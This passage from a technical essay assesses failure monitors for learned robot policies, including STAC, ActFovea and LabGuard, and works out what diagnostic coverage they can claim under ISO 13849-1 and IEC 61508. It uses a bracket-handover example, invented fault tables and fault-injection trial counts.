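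Here $a$ and $a'$ are overlapping parts of chunks from the earlier set, and $b$ and $b'$ are from the later one. The function $k$ is 1 for identical motions and falls towards 0 as the motions become more different, at a rate set by $\beta$.

Suppose the arm in the handover can offer the bracket to the worker's left or right hand. Let $k$ be 1 if two chunks have the same destination and 0 otherwise.

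| Earlier chunks | Later chunks | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Half left, half right | All left | 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |
| All to the forearm | All to the forearm | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

In the first row, two single chunks would disagree half the time even though nothing is wrong. The second row shows a normal decision between two options, and the third shows the kind of erratic change the method is meant to catch.

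STAC adds up these distances over the run. If $\hat{D}_i$ is the estimated distance between inference $i$ and the next, the score after $j$ comparisons is

$$\eta_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}_i$$

Adding them up lets slight but constant jitter trigger an alarm, even if no single distance is large.

To set the threshold, the developer runs the policy, keeps the successful runs and ranks their final scores. For 50 successful runs and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the formal version of the method uses the 49th smallest score as the threshold, since 51 × 0.95 rounds up to 49. A new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. The score never falls during a run, so a run that ends below the threshold can't have crossed it earlier.

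A 5% guarantee requires at least 19 successful runs. Agia used 10 on a real robot, and the strictest guarantee possible with 10 runs is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The quality of these runs also matters. If the policy closes the box but damages its lids, including that run makes the monitor treat damaged lids as normal. Agia also tried setting the threshold on the policy's training demonstrations instead of on its own runs, but this caused many more false alarms.

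The method needs chunks that overlap. The client in the *UniLAP* setup executes all 16 steps before requesting another chunk, so there are no overlapping actions to compare. Very frequent inference can also make the method miss failures. In a simulated block-pushing task, STAC caught 95% of failures when the robot executed 8 actions between inferences, but only 61% when it executed 2. Agia attributes this to how little the scene changes in two steps.

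Drawing hundreds of chunks also takes a lot of computation with a large model. Seligmann and colleagues compare only the chunks the policy has already produced, and smooth the result over time. Together with their feature check, this added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each inference.

### Steady mistakes

In the box-closing task, where the robots tended to fail erratically, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successful runs. When the box had unusual proportions, the alarm came after 14.7 seconds on average, in a task with a 24-second limit.

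Agia then simulated two robots covering an object with a cloth. When the object was outside the usual area, the policy tended to release the cloth smoothly before reaching it. STAC caught only 12% of the failures in this task. Successive predictions agreed with each other, as in the last row of the table, and drawing more chunks would only have measured that agreement more precisely.

### A second model watching the video

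To catch steady failures, Agia added a general-purpose vision-language model that receives about one image per second, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. The model generates questions about the video, answers them, and ends with "ok" or "failure". The system reports a failure if either monitor raises an alarm. The two monitors together caught 88% of failures in the cloth task, with 11% false alarms, using a majority vote over three prompts.

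Agia also tested the combination on a real mobile robot that pushed a chair under a table, using 10 failed and 10 successful runs.

| Monitor | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Both | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

The result is encouraging, but the test was small. At 95% confidence, the true rates could be as low as 74% for detection and as high as 39% for false alarms.

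Agia scored recorded runs, so the alarm times probably leave out the time GPT-4o took to respond, which averaged 14 seconds. Agia accepts this delay because the video model is meant for failures that don't need an urgent reaction. But a slow press into a forearm does need an urgent reaction, since the force in the earlier example reached 100 newtons after 3.3 seconds. The bracket's release could also start and finish between two images taken a second apart.

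The experiments date from 2024, and current models would probably interpret the videos better, but even a much better model can't judge what the camera doesn't show. A developer would also have to measure the newer model's response time.

### ActFovea

Yu and colleagues' monitor predicts where the gripper should appear in the image. They tested it on frozen cameras and on three disturbances that the robot could recover from, with 2,000 simulated episodes for each condition.

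| Disturbance | Success without the monitor | Success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth drift added to the action chunks | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Both cameras three frames behind | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Checkered patches over both camera images | 49.3% | 90.3% |

The monitor also repairs some inputs. When the patches hide part of the image, it reconstructs that part using clean images from before they appeared. It then checks the direction, size and smoothness of the resulting action chunk before the robot executes it.

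Without any disturbance, the success rate was 93.8% with the monitor and 93.0% without it, so unnecessary interventions can't have done much harm. Yu and colleagues don't report how often these interventions occurred. They also measure the reaction to a frozen camera by counting actions from the moment of detection, which leaves out the time detection took.

In all these tests, the policy was sound and the researchers corrupted its images or actions, which created a mismatch between the images and the monitor's predictions. A confidently wrong policy creates no such mismatch. If it commands the robot arm towards the forearm, the arm goes there, and the images show the gripper where the monitor predicts.

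### LabGuard

Explicit rules can catch a consistent mistake because they don't depend on how the policy behaves. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written laboratory rules into six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the condition, the actions it applies to, the severity and the response. Ordinary code then checks each action before the robot carries it out. A rule can stop a policy from pouring hydrochloric acid into bleach, however smooth and consistent the motion is.

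Yang and colleagues tested the system with a learned policy on 14 simulated laboratory tasks. The system intervened in 0.07% to 0.42% of control steps, and success didn't fall on any task. This suggests that the checks rarely interfere with the policy's work, but a low intervention rate doesn't show that they catch its errors.

The paper reports 0.2 to 0.6 safety violations per episode, but the monitor under test logged them, so the count leaves out any violation it failed to detect. The paper also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with a weaker rule translator to 23.8% with the full system, but this doesn't show the difference between having a monitor and having none.

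A separate pouring test, with 30 episodes per configuration, did include a robot without the monitor. With the full system, success rose from 10% to 40% and violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per episode. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the safety layer, but according to an appendix, the scoring used the same checker as the monitor. A filter on joint positions and speeds raised success to 30% by itself, so ordinary motion limits probably account for much of the improvement. The full system intervened in 3.2% of steps in this test, far more than in the main test.

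Yang and colleagues also replayed 100 scripted scenarios, 70 of them unsafe. The system caught 41 of the 70 and raised 7 false alarms. With perfectly translated rules, it would have caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that none of its rule types covered, such as reactions that release heat.

The simulator gives the monitor an exact record of what each container holds. On a real bench, the monitor would have to rely on labels, sensors or cameras, any of which can be wrong.

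Rules work best when they use a direct measurement. In the handover, a rule could keep the gripper closed until a force sensor at the wrist has measured a pull of 5 newtons for 0.2 seconds. This would prevent most early releases without having to recognise a hand. A rule against approaching a forearm is much harder to enforce because it requires recognising the forearm.

### Detection rates at a new site

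A monitor's detection rate depends on how often each kind of failure occurs. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of erratic failures and 12% of steady ones, which are STAC's rates on two different tasks. If 90% of failures are erratic, it catches 90% of all failures. If 90% are steady, it catches 21%. Training might remove a policy's erratic failures first, which would lower the detection rate even though the monitor hadn't changed.

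A monitor's alarm threshold may not hold on new tasks either. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set one monitor for 5% false alarms and measured 26.5% on held-out tasks. At that rate, a robot making 1,000 handovers a day would stop more than 250 times without reason.

Benchmarks can also make detection look easier than it is. In one study's simulations, all 262 failures ran until the 220-step time limit, while successful runs ended earlier, so a program that only counted steps could separate the two perfectly. A monitor based on lack of progress had an AUROC of 0.98 over whole episodes (guessing gives 0.5), but 0.64 over an early part of each episode. STAC's growing sum could also benefit from failures running longer, although Agia found that it grew faster in failing runs too.

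An alarm can be correct but too late. For one policy, the lack-of-progress monitor raised its alarms in failed runs at step 133 on average. Only 14 of that policy's 66 failures had any checkpoint from which it could probably still have succeeded by continuing, and in those 14 the last such checkpoint came at a median of step 44. Some monitors give useful warning on real robots. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), one monitor caught 8 of 11 failures on a stove task, with one false alarm in 8 successful runs. Its alarms came a median of two seconds before the operator stopped the robot.

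Results also vary between policies and tasks. Seligmann and colleagues tested STAC on two policies, using a score that combines missed failures and false alarms (1 is perfect). In the LIBERO-Plus simulation, STAC averaged 1.00 for X-VLA and 0.45 for π0.5, but on a real task with a drawer it scored 0.18 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. The score depends partly on how often each policy fails, but a developer still can't choose a monitor based on its results with another policy. In Agia's tests of video models, GPT-4o raised false alarms in 9% of successful runs in the box-closing task and 95% in the cloth task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 65% and 16%.

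An integrator can control false alarms by recording new successful runs at the site and using them to reset the threshold, but those runs don't show how many failures the monitor misses. To measure that, the integrator has to stage failures, for example by offering the robot a dummy forearm where it expects a palm.

### Blind spots shared by policy and monitor

A policy and its monitor can fail together when they share data, features or cameras, just as safety channels can when they share a power supply. The feature check in *VLA-FAIL* uses the policy's own network to measure distance from the training data. If that network produces nearly the same features for a forearm as for an open palm, the policy can choose the wrong one, and the check can miss the error because the distance stays small.

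A separate video model avoids this dependency, but if it uses the policy's camera, the bracket can hide the worker's hand from both models. The two may also have learned from similar images, so an unusual glove could cause errors in both.

Shared blind spots matter because they make the monitor most likely to miss the policy's worst mistakes. If a policy makes a dangerous mistake in one of every 1,000 handovers, a monitor that misses 10% of those mistakes would reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. A monitor that misses 88%, as STAC did in the cloth task, would reduce it only to about 1 in 1,140.

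Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, which is that their monitor can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They warn against relying on the monitor alone around people. They suggest adding a vision-language model, which would help catch ignored instructions if it interprets the scene correctly. A force sensor or light curtain would be a more independent addition.

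### Protection without a safety rating

A monitor without a safety rating can still prevent some accidents. Stopping an erratic arm before contact is useful even if the monitor would miss a steady mistake. If the monitor can only slow or stop the arm, the rated speed and force limits still apply whenever it misses something. Whether it can also count towards a safety claim depends on its diagnostic coverage.

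The main objection is that false alarms waste time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated that even a detector that caught every failure immediately would lose more time to unnecessary resets than it saved by stopping early if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. But they counted only execution time and resets. Near a worker, preventing one injury could justify many lost minutes, provided that the stops themselves are safe.

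The overhead from an alarm also depends on how the robot responds. When the same alarms triggered a short scripted recovery instead of a full reset, the overhead fell by a factor of 3 to 13. A handover robot could similarly slow down on a weak alarm and stop only on a strong one.

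## What diagnostic coverage can these checks claim?

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the detected dangerous failure rate divided by the total dangerous failure rate. A failure is dangerous if it could leave a person unprotected, as when a relay sticks closed and can no longer cut the motor's power. A relay that sticks open stops the machine, so it counts as a safe failure and drops out of the calculation. If $\lambda_{DD}$ is the rate of dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect and $\lambda_{DU}$ is the rate of those they miss, then

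$$DC = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_{DD} + \sum \lambda_{DU}}$$

Suppose a control board has ten dangerous failures per million hours and its diagnostics detect nine of them. Its coverage is 90%, and one undetected failure per million hours remains. Raising the coverage to 99% would reduce that rate to 0.1 per million hours.

ISO 13849-1 sorts diagnostic coverage into four bands, as Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues explain in *Functional safety of machine controls* (2019), a guide from DGUV's research institute.

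| Band | Diagnostic coverage |
|---|---|
| None | Below 60% |
| Low | 60% to below 90% |
| Medium | 90% to below 99% |
| High | 99% or more |

The standard's simplified method uses only the bottom of each band, so 80% coverage counts as 60%. The band can change a system's performance level (PL). In Lundteigen's summary of the 2023 edition, a single channel with regular tests and very reliable parts reaches PL c with low coverage and PL d with medium coverage.

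Average diagnostic coverage gives more weight to the parts of a system that fail more often. In Lundteigen's example, opening a door stops a circular saw. The door switch has 60% coverage, and the contactor that cuts the power has 75%. The contactor fails about ten times as often, so the average is 73.6%, close to the contactor's figure. Lundteigen calls this average medium, but it falls in the low band.

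### Standard values for watchdogs and plausibility checks

An engineer can work out coverage by analysing every way each component could fail, but it is quicker to look up a standard value for a common type of test. The tables in IEC 61508-2 give maximum values of 60%, 90% or 99%, and ISO 13849-1 has a similar table. The watchdog values below come from Analog Devices for IEC 61508-2 and from Hauke and colleagues for the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1.

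| What the watchdog checks | Maximum in IEC 61508-2 | Value in ISO 13849-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout only | Low (60%) | 60% |
| Timeout and minimum time (windowed) | Medium (90%) | No separate value |
| Timing and order of the program's steps | High (99%) | 90% |

The standard's list has no separate entry for challenge-and-response watchdogs. Analog Devices argues that they can detect more than a check of timing and order can, but adds that only fault injection can validate a coverage claim for a design that isn't on the list.

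ISO 13849-1 gives plausibility checks a diagnostic coverage of 0 to 99%, depending on the application. The value is 90% if the check includes a dynamic test, in which the signal has to change, and 99% if the fault detection is also of high quality. The change matters because a constant signal can hide a fault. For example, if a check compares two position sensors on one joint and one freezes while the joint is still, both keep showing the same angle, and the check detects the fault only when the joint moves.

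Simple limit checks can claim less diagnostic coverage. The standard assigns 60% to monitoring a characteristic such as response time or the range of an analogue signal, which is its closest entry to a range check on setpoints.

These values apply only if the machine can reach a safe state in time. Otherwise, the coverage is zero. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a contactor whose contacts have welded together. Detecting the weld is useless if nothing else can stop the motor in time. Likewise, a watchdog with a one-second timeout has zero coverage if the arm can reach the worker in half a second.

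The test also has to run often enough, which in a system with a single tested channel usually means at least 100 tests for each time the machine needs the safety function. If a worker steps close to the robot ten times an hour and each approach requires a lower speed, the test has to run 1,000 times an hour, or every 3.6 seconds. A test that runs immediately when the machine needs the function is also acceptable if it stops the machine before anyone can be hurt.

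A watchdog alone can't justify a diagnostic coverage rating for a whole computer. For medium or high coverage of the logic, ISO 13849-1 also requires tests of the processing unit, the fixed memory and the variable memory, each with at least 60% coverage. These tests matter for a policy computer because a flipped bit in the graphics processor's memory could change one of the policy's learned weights. Inference would take as long as before, so the watchdog wouldn't trip.

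### Hardware failures and wrong choices

The watchdog coverage values in IEC 61508-2 apply to hardware failures. A damaged processor may skip instructions or get stuck, and the watchdog detects the change in timing or order. When a policy mistakes a forearm for an open palm, the processor has still executed every instruction correctly and on time. A watchdog with 90% coverage therefore does not catch 90% of bad commands. If a policy computer had 10 dangerous hardware failures and also sent 100 dangerous commands while its hardware worked properly, the watchdog would catch about 9 of the 110, or 8%.

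The watchdog may also catch some software faults, such as a deadlock in the policy program. Hauke and colleagues note that tests can reveal systematic failures, which have a fixed cause such as a programming mistake, as well as random ones. But the 90% comes from an assessment of hardware, so it doesn't measure the share of software faults the watchdog would detect.

A wrong command is arguably a failure too. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) quotes a definition that includes operation "in any way other than as required", which surely covers pressing a steel bracket into somebody's forearm. Counting wrong commands as failures lowers the coverage a watchdog can claim, because they add to the total and the watchdog detects none of them. The definition also depends on a written requirement. "Give the bracket to the worker" is clear to a person, but a checker can't use it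 to determine which contact with the worker is acceptable.

The usual calculations also assume that failure rates stay constant. ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (2026) gives formulas that combine diagnostic coverage with each channel's failure rate, the test rate and common-cause failures. A constant rate is a reasonable approximation for electronic parts during their normal service life, but a policy's error rate can change suddenly if the factory issues new gloves or the developer loads a new version of the model.

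A manufacturer's coverage figure has a similar scope. Universal Robots' *Safety Integrity Software Tool for the Evaluation of Machine Applications* (2021) describes a safety system in which one part monitors another with high diagnostic coverage. It lists 3.15 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for the tool speed limit on the UR3, UR5 and UR10. The calculation cautiously treats every possible component fault in the safety-related parts of the control system as dangerous, but it covers only those parts. Coverage of "over 90%" on a data sheet for such a system means that the diagnostics detect failures that make up more than 90% of the dangerous failure rate of its safety components. The policy computer is outside the system, so neither the detected failures nor the total includes a setpoint that steers the bracket into a forearm.

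Road vehicles have a separate standard for hazards that arise without a fault, because a function's specification or performance is insufficient. ISO 21448, published in 2022, calls this area the "safety of the intended functionality". A typical case is a braking system that fails to recognise an overturned lorry in the road. The manufacturer has to look for the conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the known risks, and show that the risk from conditions not yet identified is acceptably low. The standard does not cover robot arms, but a learned policy that outputs a wrong command with high confidence presents the same kind of problem.

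### Coverage depends on the mix of faults

The coverage formula can still be useful for a learned policy if the developer counts dangerous faults in the policy's output instead of component failures. Suppose a fleet of robots hands over brackets for 100,000 hours, and its checks detect 99% of silent faults (no setpoints arrive), 90% of frozen output, 99% of malformed output, 90% of jumps and 5% of confidently wrong commands. The detected 5% might be commands that also break a speed limit.

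The developer then fixes most of the crashes, camera faults and chunk-switching problems but leaves the policy unchanged. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Fault | Detected | Faults before | Missed before | Faults after | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 99% | 320 | 3.2 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Frozen | 90% | 160 | 16 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Malformed | 99% | 80 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Jumping | 90% | 160 | 16 | 8 | 0.8 |
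| Confidently wrong | 5% | 80 | 76 | 80 | 76 |
| Total | | 800 | 112 | 100 | 77 |

Before the repairs, the five kinds of fault make up 40%, 20%, 10%, 20% and 10% of the total, and the coverage is

$$0.4 \times 99 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 99 + 0.2 \times 90 + 0.1 \times 5 = 86\%$$

After the repairs, the shares are 5%, 5%, 2%, 8% and 80%, and the coverage is

$$0.05 \times 99 + 0.05 \times 90 + 0.02 \times 99 + 0.08 \times 90 + 0.8 \times 5 \approx 23\%$$

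Fixing the crashes lowered the coverage from 86% to 23%, even though the checks work exactly as before and the robots are safer, with missed faults down from 112 to 77. A developer who reported only coverage would seem to have made the system worse, and could restore the old figure by making the software crash more often. The rate of missed faults is therefore a better measure of danger.

Even if the conventional checks, after the repairs, caught every silent, frozen, malformed and jumping fault, coverage would rise only from 23% to 24%. The checks would have to catch about 52% of the confidently wrong commands for coverage to reach the low band at 60%, and about 89% for it to reach 90%.

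The result also depends on which faults the developer counts as dangerous. Suppose a crash only makes the arm stop at its last target, and the developer shows that stopping there is harmless for all 320 silent faults in the original mix. Without those faults, the checks miss about 109 of 480 dangerous faults, so the coverage is 77% instead of 86%. Counting harmless crashes as dangerous therefore raises the calculated coverage here, even though it seems cautious.

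### How much coverage a rare mistake needs

High coverage is not enough if the policy makes dangerous mistakes too often. The rate that gets past the checks is

$$\lambda_{DU} = (1 - DC)\,\lambda_D$$

where $\lambda_D$ is the rate of dangerous commands. Suppose the policy sends one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, or 10⁻³ per hour, and the developer wants no more than 10⁻⁶ per hour to get through. The checks may then miss only one in 1,000, so they need 99.9% coverage.

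The target of 10⁻⁶ is the upper limit for PL d. A performance level describes how rarely a safety function fails, so using the same number for a policy's commands is only a comparison. The comparison also leaves out the worker's chance of avoiding injury. Under ISO 13849-1, an engineer chooses the required performance level based on that chance, the severity of the injury and how often people are exposed.

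| Dangerous commands from the policy | Coverage needed for 10⁻⁶ per hour |
|---|---|
| One per 8 hours | 99.9992% |
| One per 1,000 hours | 99.9% |
| One per 10,000 hours | 99% |
| One per 100,000 hours | 90% |
| One per 1,000,000 hours | None |

At 1,000 handovers per eight-hour shift, one dangerous command per 1,000 hours is one in 125,000 handovers. Even a policy that reliable would need more diagnostic coverage than 99%, the maximum in the standards' tables. A policy that makes one dangerous mistake per 1,000 handovers belongs in the top row.

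A developer could try to reach 99.9% coverage by combining two monitors. If each missed 3% of dangerous commands and their misses were independent, the pair would miss only 0.09% of them. But if one in ten of each monitor's misses came from a shared blind spot, the pair would miss about 0.37%, nearly four times the 0.1% that the target allows. Hauke and colleagues illustrate the same problem with two tests that each have 60% coverage. Together the tests might reach about 90%, but if they detect the same failures, the total stays at 60%.

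Reducing the policy's error rate is just as effective as improving the checks. If training made dangerous commands ten times rarer, the required coverage would fall from 99.9% to 99%. The developer would have to measure both the error rate and the coverage again, because the remaining mistakes might be the hardest for the monitor to detect.

### Measuring coverage by fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose and recording whether the check reacts in time. If a developer runs $n$ independent trials and the check catches every fault, the trials support a coverage of at least $DC$ with 95% confidence when

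$$DC^{\,n} \leq 0.05$$

For 99% coverage, the number of trials $n$ must be at least 299, because a check with only 99% coverage has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing all 299.

| Coverage to support | Trials needed with no miss |
|---|---|
| 60% | 6 |
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

If the check misses one fault, the developer needs 473 trials in total to support a claim of 99% coverage. The developer has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials after a miss until the result looks good enough would make the confidence figure too high.

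A trial should count as a success only if the whole protection works. For the bracket handover, the developer could use tests like these.

| Fault | How to inject it | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Stop the policy program while the arm is crossing the bench | The arm travels beyond its allowed distance |
| Frozen | Keep replaying one camera image | The arm follows an image older than the limit |
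| Malformed | Replace a joint value with NaN | The value reaches the motion controller |
| Jumping | Add 0.8 radians to one joint target | The arm follows the jump |
| Confidently wrong | Place a dummy forearm where the policy expects a palm, and keep the trials in which it reaches for the forearm | The bracket presses on the dummy with more than the permitted force |

With 299 valid trials for each fault, the developer would need 1,495 in total. At two minutes each, that is about 50 hours of testing, which is manageable. But the developer should vary the arm's speed and position, the phase of the handover, and the load on the computer and network, because stopping the program 299 times at the same point in the same motion, with the same load on the computer, is little better than doing it once.

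The result applies only to the kinds of fault the developer injected. If 299 trials contain only crashes, frozen images, NaN values and jumps, and the checks catch them all, the developer might report 99% coverage. But if 80% of dangerous faults in the factory are confidently wrong commands and the checks catch 5% of those, the true coverage is at most 24%.

In studies of learned policies, a check's apparent coverage depends strongly on which fault the researchers inject. In simulations by Suh and colleagues, a joint-speed limit would have caught the learned policy π0.5 in most episodes with a frozen scene camera, in fewer than half with a frozen wrist camera, and in none with a black scene image.

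Yu and colleagues' test of ActFovea comes closer to a measurement of coverage. The monitor detected the fault in all 2,000 frozen-camera episodes. If those episodes were independent, they would support a coverage of at least about 99.85% with 95% confidence. They came from only 40 tasks, however, so the true uncertainty is larger. The figure also applies only to frozen cameras in that simulator with that policy.

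LabGuard caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenarios, or 59%. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 69%, so the test doesn't show whether the monitor reaches even the 60% needed for low coverage. Yang and colleagues also chose the scenarios themselves, so the proportion caught is weak evidence of coverage in a laboratory where some of those hazards are common and others almost never occur.

Choosing representative faults is much easier for hardware than for a learned policy. An engineer can list the ways a relay or wire fails, such as sticking, breaking or short-circuiting, and estimate how often each happens. Nobody has a similar list for the ways a policy can misread a bench, and a test with a dummy forearm covers one mistake the developer has already thought of.

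The alternative is to collect real mistakes during operation and check how many the monitor catches. At one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, collecting 299 would take 299,000 hours, or about 34 years with one robot running continuously. A fleet of 100 robots could do it in about four months, provided separate protection prevented injuries and somebody identified every dangerous command, including those the monitor missed. A new version of the policy might then make different mistakes.

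### An independent monitor or evidence about the model

A manufacturer can try to base the whole safety claim on an independent monitor. Conventional safety functions then have to keep the robot from hurting anyone, whatever command the policy sends. The alternative is to also require evidence about the model, such as test results and a measured rate of dangerous commands.

One reason to rely on the monitor is that it is easier to verify than the policy. To show with 95% confidence that a policy sends fewer than one dangerous command per million hours, a developer would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous command. That is 342 years for one robot, and an update to the model could invalidate the result. A speed limit in the safety controller works the same way after every update. It is also far simpler than a neural network, so an assessor has a realistic chance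 of examining it completely.

This works when the safety function can make every possible command tolerable. If the robot holds a blunt, light object and rated limits keep its speed and force low enough to make any contact tolerable, including clamping, the policy's error rate doesn't affect the claim for collisions. It still affects how often the robot bumps into people, and few workers would accept frequent bumps even if nobody was injured.

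For hazards that the arm's safety functions don't prevent, such as an early release of the bracket or the wrong chemical, the manufacturer has to change the equipment, add a suitable safety function or show that the policy rarely makes the mistake.

A monitor's coverage figure also depends on the policy it checks. In the invented fleet, the same checks had 86% coverage with one mix of faults and 23% with another. A manufacturer who claims 86% is therefore making an assumption about the mix of faults upstream, even if the safety argument never mentions the policy. To turn coverage into a rate of missed dangerous commands, the manufacturer also needs to know how often the policy sends them. Only a monitor that catches every dangerous command avoids this dependence on the policy.

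Evidence about the model needs to support only part of the target. A test of 3,000 hours without a dangerous command would support a rate below one per 1,000 hours. Ten robots running 16 hours a day could complete it in 19 days. Independent protection would then have to reduce the rate by the remaining factor of 1,000. The developer would need to repeat the test after a significant change to the model, the gripper or the workplace, because any of these could change the error rate.

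A modest test of the model is worth requiring whenever the rated limits don't cover a serious hazard. It can't replace those limits, because even 3,000 clean hours are far fewer than a million. But without the test, the manufacturer has no basis for deciding how good the monitor needs to be.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

International standards allow for both approaches, but the detailed requirements are still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, January 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. A robot with a learned policy and a separate safety controller falls under the second case. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes risks and methods but sets no requirements that a manufacturer could certify against.

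The TS 22440 series is meant to add those requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body DIN's page on Part 1, the document sets requirements for the same three uses and must be applied together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says it applies to all types of AI unless stated otherwise and gives specific details on machine learning. Part 3 contains worked examples. ISO/IEC closed voting and comments on its committee draft on 11 April 2026.

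An older report specifically on machines, TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), explains how a risk assessment can include machine learning that acts within specific limits. It excludes machines whose learned behaviour can go beyond such limits with unpredictable effects, as well as AI in safety-related sensors and controls. A developer who wants to use the report for a learned policy therefore first has to show that something enforces the limits.

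The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published version, though a new edition is close. IEC registered the final draft of Part 2, which covers hardware and systems, for approval on 29 May 2026. The vote closed on 13 November, but IEC (2026) still lists the edition as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as its expected publication date.

The revised Part 2 adds requirements for diagnostic functions. Part 3, which covers software, refers to these requirements for any software used in diagnostics, so they could affect a developer who wants credit for a software monitor. IEC (2026) also lists a separate annex in Part 3 with guidance on "data driven systems". The summary of changes doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether the annex will help with neural networks.
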